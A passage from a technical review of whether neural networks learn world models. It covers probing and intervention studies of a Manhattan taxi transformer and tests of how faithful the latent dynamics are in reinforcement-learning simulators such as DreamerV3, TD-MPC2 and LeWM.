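| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the easy setting, the trained network's score differed by only 0.006 from the 0.120 of an untrained network with the same design, well within the variation between runs. The shuffled control alone would have made this result look like a clear success for training. The scores were probably similar because random parameters preserve information about the input, as in Karvonen's untrained chess network, and the tokens in the easy setting nearly identify the state. The clusters would then follow the source's transitions because the input does. Training clearly improved the match only in the medium setting.

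Comparison with untrained networks also weakens the evidence for learned beliefs. In the easy setting, a linear probe recovered the exact beliefs from the trained networks with an R² of 0.925, but it did almost as well on untrained ones. In every setting, a probe on the last four tokens did better than either. A high probe score is evidence of learning only where it exceeds the score on an untrained network. Likewise, recovered transitions are evidence of learning only where they match the source better than an untrained network's do. Shuffling the labels doesn't test either of these. The fractal in Mess3 is less open to this objection than most results, because Shai and colleagues followed it through training and saw it improve.

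Even an untrained network is sometimes too weak a baseline. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text steered by a hidden variable with eight values. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the model's internal state, but also did fairly well on a control model that had seen all eight values just as often. The difference in R² was only about 0.08, which the paper attributes to the first model having learned how one value leads to the next.

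*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests whether the network uses the structure by swapping in an activation from another sequence, taken either from the same cluster or from a different one. The activations come from real runs, so the test avoids putting the network in an artificial state. In the easy setting, a swap between clusters changed the output 27 times as much as a swap within one. The trained network's later layers therefore respond to the distinctions between clusters, even though an untrained network has similar clusters.

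A swap replaces the whole activation, including any trace of the latest tokens, so it can't show that the network represents the hidden state separately from those tokens. Like the Othello edits, it tests only the next prediction, not how the network updates its state.

In the hard setting, swaps between clusters still had about three times the effect of swaps within them, but both effects were tiny. Abdullah X also replaced activations with the average of a chosen cluster. In the easy and medium settings, using the right cluster moved the output towards the tokens that the corresponding state emits, while using a wrong one did not. In the hard setting, the right and wrong clusters worked equally well. The networks still predicted almost perfectly there, so the problem is the description in terms of four discrete states. When the tokens reveal so little, an ideal observer is rarely confident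 about any state, and a network can predict well by slightly adjusting a continuous belief.

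## A street-navigation network judged by its outputs and by its workings

Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested the outputs of their Manhattan taxi networks and concluded that even the one trained on random walks was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues later examined that network's activations and concluded that it contains an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the current position on it. Because both groups studied the same trained parameters, this is the most direct comparison so far between behavioural tests and inspection.

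### Reading and editing the taxi's position

Beckmann and colleagues represented each intersection by an average instead of a fitted probe. They recorded the residual stream on many visits to an intersection v, took the mean c_v and subtracted the overall mean c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄

The result, u_v, is the intersection's feature. Finding the mean nearest to the current activations gives an estimate of the position on a new ride. After layer 18, this estimate was the right intersection, out of about 4,500, in 99.7 per cent of cases. On another 6,000 rides, it was right at least nine times in ten for 99.6 per cent of the intersections.

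To test whether the network uses the position, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the destination D lies one move north of intersection X and one move west of intersection T. The taxi has just reached X, so it should go north. The researchers changed the activations h at the latest move, once, at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the network now works from T, it should go west, even though the list of moves still leads to X. It chose the right move for T in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. It never did so without an edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of scenes with the features of random intersections. Directions from a linear probe worked in at most 59 per cent, much less often than the averages, although the probe read the position almost as accurately.

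The researchers chose the layer and the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, which may have slightly inflated the 93 per cent figure. But they also ran the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes. It succeeded in more than half of the scenes for 94 per cent of the intersections, and raised the average probability of the right move from 10 to 57 per cent.

### From one intersection to the next

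The Othello edits tested only the next prediction, not how the network updates its board. Beckmann and colleagues tested updating in the taxi network. They inserted the feature of one intersection, fed in a legal move, and recorded which of 4,516 intersection features grew most at the next step. They replaced the rest of the prompt with averages, so that the answer could not come from any particular ride. The feature of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the network can compute a new position from an old one and a move.

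The researchers also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the next intersection in that direction. At intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the correct neighbour 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent with shuffled labels.

Another experiment examined how the network keeps track of its position during a ride. When the network processes the latest move, its attention heads can read the stored vectors of all the earlier ones. Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from those earlier vectors and checked whether they could still decode the current intersection. On rides of about 30 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. It was 60 per cent when they left the most recent earlier position in place, 91.7 per cent with the last six and 99.2 per cent with the last twenty. When they removed the traces of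 the earlier moves instead, accuracy was still 99 per cent.

So at each step the network relies on a *look-back window* of recent positions instead of recounting the whole ride. Its 18 layers are too few to follow a ride of 30 moves one move at a time, so it must process several moves at once at some point and cannot be a simple running counter. The experiment changed only the information available to the last step, so it doesn't show how the network computed the earlier positions.

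### A compass for the destination

An accurate position tells a driver which turns exist, but not which of them to take. Applying the logit lens to an intersection's mean activations alone gives exactly the legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. To find out how the network chooses among them, Beckmann and colleagues sorted moments from the rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, θ_b, and averaged the activations in each group to get μ_b. They had already subtracted each intersection's own average. From the group averages they built two directions:

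v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b  and  v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

Together these define a plane in which the angle of the activations indicates the bearing of the destination. On new rides, the median error was 18 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. When the researchers rotated the activations in this plane to a chosen bearing for 12 moves, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18 degrees.

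For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass reduced arrivals from 94 to 23 per cent of rides, but more than 99 per cent of the moves remained legal. Removing a random plane made no difference. A test that scores only whether a whole route is valid would count a missed destination and an illegal turn as the same failure, although they can come from different parts of the network.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Because the network learned from random walks, its successful routes are on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest path. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that ratio to 1.3, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 95 to 89 per cent. The network therefore has most of the information it needs for direct routes, even though its training did not require them.

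### How a wrong intersection takes over

The 4,516 intersection features are in superposition in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of their variance. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so activating one feature also partly activates others.

Beckmann and colleagues measured two quantities at each step. The *signal*, which they call the "write", is how far the activations extend in the direction of the true intersection. The *noise* is how far they typically extend in the directions of a fixed sample of intersections. The signal has to be strong enough that noise doesn't make some other feature stronger than the true intersection's.

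Suppose a wrong intersection's feature has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one. If the signal is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in their repairs, the wrong feature gets 0.65 × 509 ≈ 331 from the overlap alone, and noise would have to add more than 178 to put it ahead. If the signal drops to 171, the gap is only 60. For an unrelated feature, with a similarity of 0.08, the gap is 468 when the signal is 509 but only 157 when it is 171. As the signal weakens, noise can first put similar features ahead, and then almost any feature.

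The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route is unlikely, and at intersections whose features overlap with many others. The noise grows with the number of moves. Long rides that are still far from their destination are therefore the hardest, and training contains hardly any of them. The median training ride starts 9 moves from its destination, while the random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map are a median of 32 moves apart. States with at least 60 moves behind them and 20 to go make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary driving and 5.4 per cent of rides between random pairs, where they account for 57 per cent of the exits from the street network.

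#### Why most slips do no harm

Some mistakes about position are harmless, such as confusing the walker's positions 2 and 3. The arrangement of the taxi network's features makes harmless mistakes more likely. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal moves into 104 groups, and 91 per cent of the features were more similar to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this *affordance packing*, after the term "affordance" for an action that a situation allows.

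When the network briefly placed the taxi at the wrong intersection and then recovered, the features for the wrong and correct intersections typically had a similarity of 0.65, and the two intersections allowed the same moves. The next turn was therefore still legal, and the look-back window gave the network a chance to correct itself. When the error led to an illegal move, the features were less similar (0.38), and the intersections shared only about a third of their legal moves.

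The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by cause and then tried to repair them. The last column shows how much of an illegal move's probability disappeared when they cleared the noise but left the signal for the true intersection unchanged.

| What happened before the illegal move | Share of cases | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong feature that overlaps with the true one was strongest | 25% | 80% |
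| The true feature was strongest, but weaker wrong ones still favoured illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong feature with little relation to the true one was strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop had become active, with unusually high noise | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves almost no probability, but random sampling picked one anyway.

The reverse experiment supports this explanation more strongly. In 400 states where the network represented its position correctly, the researchers added the direction for a wrong intersection to its activations. At the highest strength, the network's top move became illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and every one of these illegal moves was legal at the added intersection. A random direction made the top move illegal in 12 per cent of cases. The explanation therefore predicts which illegal moves appear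 as well as how often.

The reason the signal weakens is less clear. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, weakened it in 87 per cent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network has learned this adjustment but don't know its purpose. "Noise" is also a label for activity they could not fully explain. This activity varies from visit to visit and is spread over much of the map, but it is not completely random.

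### What the behavioural tests measured

According to Beckmann and colleagues, most of the false streets in Vafa and colleagues' drawing mark places where the network lost track of its position or where other intersections interfered with it. Even on these difficult rides, Beckmann's team could decode the true intersection 99 per cent of the time. Only 8.5 per cent of the rides left the street network, although about 19 per cent failed to reach their destination.

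In the detour test, a single forced turn weakened the signal no more than a turn the network chose itself. But adversarial detours almost always lead away from the destination, and by the sixtieth move the taxi was typically about 30 moves from it. The test therefore produces long, unlikely rides far from their destination, and the signal is weakest under these conditions. When three turns in four were detours, the network made an illegal move on 26 per cent of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 11 per cent.

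Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes for the compression test, and 94 pairs failed. Both routes decoded to the correct intersection in all 146 pairs, and the failures appeared later, in the continuations.

One check used 60 fixed pairs of 12-move routes and varied only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away. It fell to 0.17 when the destination was more than 60 moves away, although the decoder still placed both routes at the right intersection. The typical continuation also grew from 17 moves to 85, and the rate of illegal moves rose about 150-fold.

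A single rejected move fails a pair, so longer continuations make failure more likely. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain about 2,550 moves. If each move had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair would pass only 8 per cent of the time. With 17-move continuations and the same error rate, it would pass 60 per cent of the time. A low compression score for this network therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to finish a long ride without a mistake.

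A high compression score can also be misleading. Very early in training, a smaller taxi network had a compression score of 0.40, even though 98 per cent of its rides between random pairs contained an illegal move. A network can give two histories the same continuations because it is wrong about both in the same way.

### How much of the earlier verdict survives

If losing the position causes the failures, supplying it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature of the true intersection after every move.

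| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that arrived | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the illegal rides between random pairs, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The edit may have been too weak, since it acted at a single layer with a fixed strength, or these rides may also fail for other reasons. The result shows that the rest of the network can make good use of a clear position, but the network could not make this edit on its own, because the edit relied on the experimenter's knowledge of the true position.

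The network's failures are real despite this analysis, and it still falls short of Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering a world. Someone who wants to use it for long trips has good reason to trust the behavioural tests. But the inspection shows that it was a mistake to infer false streets in the network's map from false streets in its outputs. So the network probably needs practice at keeping track of its location on long rides, rather than the better street information that a network with a poor map would need.

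Beckmann and colleagues also argue that the network meets the philosophers' conditions for representing a structure, since its features correspond to the map and the teleportation test shows that it exploits them. The evidence does not fully support the second part of this claim, because swapping one position for another does not test Williams's requirement that later processing be sensitive to the relations among the features. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the network uses the geographical layout of its intersection features.

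#### Networks with poor maps

Beckmann and colleagues turned their measurements into *mechanistic indicators*, scores for separate abilities that can be compared across networks. They scored the two taxi networks trained on shortest paths and two smaller networks from Teoh and colleagues, which have as many layers as the large random-walk network but only 384 dimensions.

| Network | Intersections decoded | Next intersection (probe) | Compass error | Random-pair rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that arrived |
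|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 26° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 18° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

For the shortest-path networks, inspection and behavioural tests agree, so the earlier verdict holds. Teleportation succeeded in only about 30 per cent of scenes, compared with more than 80 per cent for the random-walk networks, but the researchers could still steer the shortest-path networks by the compass. These networks had learned which way to head without learning the streets well, which is roughly what one would expect from training on direct routes to a destination.

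The networks' low decoding scores probably understate how much information about position their activations contain. In a separate experiment on the first network, a linear probe identified the intersection 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the method based on averages. But the probe's directions were even less effective for teleportation than the averages. The position is in the activations, but the researchers could not show that the network reliably uses it in the form they found.

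#### Similar maps, fewer slips

The small random-walk networks made fewer errors than the large one, but their maps were about equally good, so comparing the maps alone would have missed the difference. On rides between random pairs of intersections, the large network put the taxi at the wrong intersection in 1.5 per cent of steps, the small one in 0.6 per cent and the small next-latent one in 0.2 per cent.

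The large network's features are the least crowded of the three, with an average angle of 48 degrees to the nearest neighbour, so the measurements don't support blaming its slips on crowding. The next-latent network's features are the most crowded, with an average angle of 42 degrees. Overlap makes slips possible, but it evidently doesn't determine how often they occur. Training time may matter more. The small networks made six passes through the data, about 28 billion tokens in all, and the large one made a single pass of 4.7 billion. Since size and training time both differ, we can't conclude from this comparison that small networks are better.

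### Training a network to predict its own next state

To encourage a transformer to keep a belief state in its current vector, Teoh and colleagues' next-latent training adds a small MLP, p, that works as a dynamics model. It receives the network's final vector h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, and predicts the next final vector:

ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})

The training loss then has three parts:

L = L_token + λ₁ L_vector + λ₂ L_output

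The first part of the training loss is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. The second penalises the distance between ĥ_{t+1} and the actual h_{t+1}. The third penalises differences between the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. The second and third parts treat the actual vector as a fixed target, to discourage the network from making its vectors alike. For the taxi rides, the MLP also had to predict up to eight moves ahead from its own earlier predictions. After training, the transformer works without the MLP.

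For the network to predict the vector that follows "north", its current vector must encode where north leads from its position. We would therefore expect the method to improve the network's knowledge of streets, and the table shows the clearest gain there, from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent. The comparison is fair because the two networks are the same size and were trained on the same data, but it rests on one network of each kind.

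Teoh and colleagues also found that the next-latent network's final vectors were more compact, using about 53 dimensions by their measure, compared with 160 for the standard network. But a network trained to predict several moves ahead used only 58, and its compression score was no better than the standard network's, so compactness alone does not make a network's continuations consistent.

The benefits outside taxi rides are uneven. On a task designed to require looking ahead, in which the network must choose the right arm of a star-shaped graph before following it to the end, the method solved nearly all cases at every size, while the other methods failed on some or all of them. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent. The dynamics model was more impressive there. Although it was trained to predict two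 steps ahead, its latent rollouts on Wikipedia text were good enough for the full model to accept between four and five drafted tokens at a time, in addition to the one it would have produced anyway.

### The order in which abilities appear

Beckmann and colleagues trained another small network on random walks, with ordinary next-token prediction, and applied their indicators along the way.

| Training step | Exact legal moves from features | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Random-pair rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that arrived |
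|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 78° | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 25° | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 97.6% | 87.0% | 60% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18° | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77% |

By step 1,500, the network had a usable compass, and the average activations at most intersections already gave the right set of legal moves. But from the activations on a single visit, the researchers could identify the intersection only about half the time, and almost every long ride still contained an illegal move. The network got better at long rides and detours later, as its internal estimate of position became more reliable.

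The features followed a matching course, first gathering into groups with the same legal moves. This grouping was strongest around step 10,000, after which the features within each group moved further apart. Vafa and colleagues (2025) had found that networks tend to merge states with the same legal moves and treated this as a sign of a missing world model. In this run, the grouping was an early stage in learning a world model, and in the large taxi network, the grouping that remained limits the harm from slips. The researchers followed only one run, so other networks may learn in a different order.

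Between steps 30,000 and 300,000, the probes' accuracy in identifying the next intersection rose from 72 to 83 per cent, but results on an intervention test got worse. When the researchers inserted a feature and fed in a move, the correct next intersection was among the top five in 59 per cent of cases at step 30,000 and only 32 per cent at step 300,000. The next-latent network, which has the best street probe, scored 17.5 per cent on this test. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the test is poorly suited to mature networks because it supplies a single earlier position instead of a full look-back window, and they prefer the probe. They may be right, but that leaves strong interventional evidence of a usable street map only in the large network.

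### Structure that a model represents but does not use

The taxi network uses its map, though unreliably. Other models have a correct representation that seems to have little effect on what they do. Balogh and Jelasity found signs of this in chess networks. When an opponent forced a network into an illegal move, the board decoded by a probe tended to be more accurate than the network's move. Training the networks to make the board readable also hardly reduced their illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the decoded board has only a weak causal link to the predictions. But their probe read the same vector as the output layer, and in Othello networks the board remains readable in the last layers, where edits to it no longer change the predictions as intended. An earlier copy of the chess board may therefore still affect the network's moves.

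Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied the gap between a language model representing a new structure in its prompt and using that representation. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and *inert* if it is decodable but unused. They arranged unrelated words on a hidden line or grid and wrote prompts that listed the words along a random walk, or as pairs of neighbours for the lines. As the list grew, the models' vectors for neighbouring words became more alike and came to reflect the hidden layout.

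In one test, four open models had to name a word that could come next in a list. They did this reliably when they continued the list directly. When the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, they did poorly, even though their vectors reflected the layout just as well.

In the other test, the prompt gave examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy, on the smallest grid, was about 40 per cent. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so not all of the failures came from an inability to learn the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

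Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, but they did not edit them, and their measurements suggest a more specific explanation. The representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the walk. The models may therefore have had a good map where they read the walk but a poor one where they needed it. Success at continuing the list is also weak evidence that they used the map for that task, because a model can often name a legal next word by copying one that followed the current word earlier.

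When a model's representation is poor, it is hard to tell whether its mistakes occur because the representation is incomplete or because it is unused. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes the spatial information in language models as fragmented and only weakly integrated into their decisions. But its linear probes recovered the relevant spatial variables with an R² of at most about 0.4. A model with such a rough representation could make many mistakes even if it used all the information in it.

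## Networks trained to simulate an environment for control

Beckmann and colleagues had to search the taxi network for a map because nobody had built one into it. In a latent simulator, by contrast, engineers include two networks specifically to model the world. An encoder produces the internal state z, and a dynamics network predicts the next z. A controller uses the predictions to choose actions. Because both networks produce z, researchers can compare the z that the dynamics network predicts for a step with the z that the encoder produces once that step has happened.

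### Three ways to train a latent simulator

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM differ in what they learn to predict and in how the controller uses the predictions.

DreamerV3 learns to predict the reward, the next z and whether the episode continues. It also learns to reconstruct the observed image from z. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this forces all information about the image through the internal state. A policy network then learns to act from latent rollouts, guided by a value network that estimates future reward. Once trained, the policy chooses actions without planning ahead. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the same settings work on more than 150 tasks.

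Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, left out the redrawing of images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training loss in simplified form as the sum of three errors:

‖r̂ − r‖² + ‖Q̂(z, a) − y‖² + ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Training reduces the errors in the predicted reward r̂, the predicted value Q̂ (the future reward expected after action a, with training target y) and the predicted next internal state ẑ′. At each step, the controller uses the latent model to search for a good sequence of actions.

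LeWM, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced, uses neither rewards nor redrawn images. Its loss is

‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

With the first term alone, the encoder could give every image the same z, which would make the prediction always right but useless. The second term prevents this collapse by pushing the internal states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. To act, LeWM encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state is close to the encoded goal. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again from the new observation.

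Developers mostly judge such systems by task reward, a behavioural test of the whole agent. A high reward does not show whether the dynamics network predicted well or the rest of the agent made up for its mistakes.

### A definition of faithfulness

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider published a study that tests the dynamics network separately. Let s be the true state, f the environment's own rule for the next state, and r(s) the internal state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. A latent world model with learned dynamics f̂ is faithful if it meets two conditions:

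1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
2. Different true states always have different internal states.

For the walker, the first condition means that applying "right" to the code for position 2 gives the code for position 3. The second means that positions 2 and 3 cannot share a code. This definition covers the effects of actions, which the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left to later work. It is also stricter, because it requires the complete state and not only the parts that matter for one task.

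*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how nearly a network meets the first condition. The experimenter encodes the start of a recorded episode, then lets the dynamics network predict H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. The score is

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

where ẑ_H is the predicted internal state and z_H is the one that the encoder gives after seeing what really happened. A perfect score is 100 per cent, and zero is no better than always predicting the average.

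A high LRC can be misleading, because an internal state is easy to predict if it leaves out everything in the environment that is hard to predict. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that stays in place throughout an episode. An encoder that recorded only the target's position would allow perfect predictions without representing the arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes that decode the true state from z.

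They also showed, by deliberately damaging a model, that probes alone are not enough. The task was CartPole, in which a controller swings a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The controller planned with the true simulator, so there was no learned model at first. When they left the encoding intact and added noise to the simulator's transitions, the probes stayed perfect while LRC and reward fell. Probing encoded observations could not detect this fault because the dynamics are not used to produce the encodings.

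They then kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, although the probes still did well and the reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore shows that prediction and encoding don't match, but not which of them is wrong.

### High rewards from poor rollouts

The main experiment used CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum. In Pendulum, a controller swings a single pendulum upright. The true state of each environment can be described with only three to six numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each of the three designs on true states and on images, with four training runs per combination. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

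The table gives some of the CartPole results. "Velocity error" is the probe's error as a percentage of the error after shuffling the labels. In the last two rows, the encoder received a single image and the true velocities.

| Network and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
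| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward when given images and velocities as when given the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly worthless. LeWM predicted far better from the same images and velocities but could not do the task. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, which are only 0.6 seconds of simulated time, so good predictions over 30 steps may not be enough for a controller that depends entirely on them.

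With ordinary images and no velocities, DreamerV3 scored 63.8 per cent at ten steps, TD-MPC2 29.6 and LeWM 96.7. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This claim holds for the versions trained on images, but it seems too strong for LeWM trained on true states, which solved CartPole and came close to meeting both conditions.

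The scores are also hard to compare between designs because each network is scored in its own internal coordinates. A network whose z contains many unpredictable but irrelevant details will get a low LRC even if it predicts the pole well. Decoding the rollouts into physical units partly addresses this problem. For all three designs trained on images, the predicted pole angle drifted from the true one within 30 steps. The random episodes are another reason for caution, since DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 collect their own training data and may predict better in the situations a skilled controller produces.

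#### The missing velocities

The probe results suggest that inaccurate encoding of velocities is one cause of the poor rollouts. When decoding positions, the probes' error was in most cases 0 to 7 per cent of their error after shuffling, compared with 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. The velocity errors were much larger for networks trained on images. A single image does not show how fast objects are moving, so the encoder has to infer velocities from several. Errors were largest at high speeds, where a small mistake quickly leads to a wrong position.

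To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities to the encoder during training and at the start of each rollout. TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent. DreamerV3 did not improve, perhaps because the velocities reached only the part that interprets observations, not the part that predicts without them.

LeWM also failed when its input contained the complete state in an inconvenient form, so missing velocities can't be the whole explanation. The researchers passed the five numbers that describe CartPole through fixed, invertible layers, which lose no information, before giving them to the encoder. LeWM solved the task with one such layer but not with two or three.

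### Why a controller can succeed with a poor simulator

A controller that replans at every step replaces each long prediction after one step. It also only has to rank the actions correctly. If the model predicts that pushing left will leave the pole 10 degrees from upright and pushing right 20 degrees, but the true angles are 30 and 50, the controller still chooses correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may also hold information about what will happen, and so compensate for a poor dynamics network. LeWM has no policy or value network, which would explain why its reward depends so heavily on its rollouts.

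A simulator can also help train an agent without being accurate enough to replace the environment. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn partly inside their own world models, including DreamerV3. They froze each finished world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. Possible scores in real Pong range from −21 to 21.

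| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern appeared in other games too, not just Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 games, depending on which of the four agents was tested. When another program controlled the paddle inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction in mid-air.

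Lu and colleagues suggest that these models act as local data augmenters, generating extra experience close to what the current policy is doing while fresh data from the real game keeps correcting them. To test this, they froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts, and TWISTER did too, but less so. Simulus did not, and STORM showed no steady trend, so the explanation covers only part of the gap. A new policy trained inside a frozen model also starts by playing badly, which produces situations that may be rare in the data from a skilled agent's later training, and it can learn to exploit the model's errors. Its failure therefore does not directly measure how accurately the model predicts skilled play.

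Part of the problem in Pong may be that the ball covers very few pixels, so a model can redraw the screen almost perfectly without it. An extra penalty for errors in the ball's region raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 6 to 12 points, but all of the policies still lost on average.

### Should reward-trained models be faithful?

An agent's model can give exactly the right values for a task even if its dynamics are wrong. Suppose the walker earns a reward only for reaching position 3, and later rewards count for less. Positions 2 and 4 then have the same value, because both are one step from the goal. A model in which moving right from 1 leads to 4 instead of 2 therefore gives every action its correct value. Researchers call such models value-equivalent. Training on the values of this one task cannot correct the mistake.

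A second goal at position 5 would correct it, since 4 is much closer to that goal than 2 is. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many goals it takes to determine the dynamics. In a world with finitely many states and no randomness, the values for one reward function are enough, for almost any choice of that function. The walker's goal at 3 is an exception because of its symmetry. If actions have random outcomes, having as many goals as states is enough for almost all reward functions.

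Letcher and colleagues also extracted the dynamics from agents that had learned values but no separate world model. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the reward at the next state plus the discounted value of that state. They kept the learned values fixed and searched for the transitions that satisfied the equation, whereas ordinary value learning takes the transitions as given and adjusts the values.

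A Reacher agent was trained on true states with four goals, all fingertip positions. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the dynamics extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained inside the extracted model was almost optimal at reaching a chosen joint velocity, although none of the original goals involved joint velocity. Poor values can yield such accurate dynamics probably because value learning makes the values consistent with one another across real transitions, even when they are wrong.

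Training on one reward gives no general reason to expect a faithful model, but training on several goals may be enough. The value network may also contain accurate dynamics while the dynamics network remains inaccurate. Extracting the transitions that TD-MPC2's values imply would test whether this explains its high rewards. Reward training cannot be the only cause of unfaithful models, because LeWM never receives a reward and its predictions from images were also inaccurate.

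### Ball and paddle in Atari simulators

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined the internals of two Atari simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), converts each image into tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer. Zhang's version used 16 tokens per image. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise in stages.

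Zhang fitted linear probes to 10,000 frames from each of Breakout and Pong, taking the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the R² for Breakout at the best layer.

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
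| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, because a probe can decode both from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are better evidence. In Pong, probes recovered its position from both networks with an R² of at least 0.95. But the comparison with the baselines probably exaggerates the gain from training. The baseline probes scored around −1.2, while always guessing the average would score zero, which suggests that they overfitted their training frames. A more heavily constrained probe might recover the ball's position better from the pixels or the untrained network.

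These results also mostly concern the encoder. In IRIS, the part that converts images to tokens gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly handles change over time. Probes for positions in single frames cannot fully test this suggestion.

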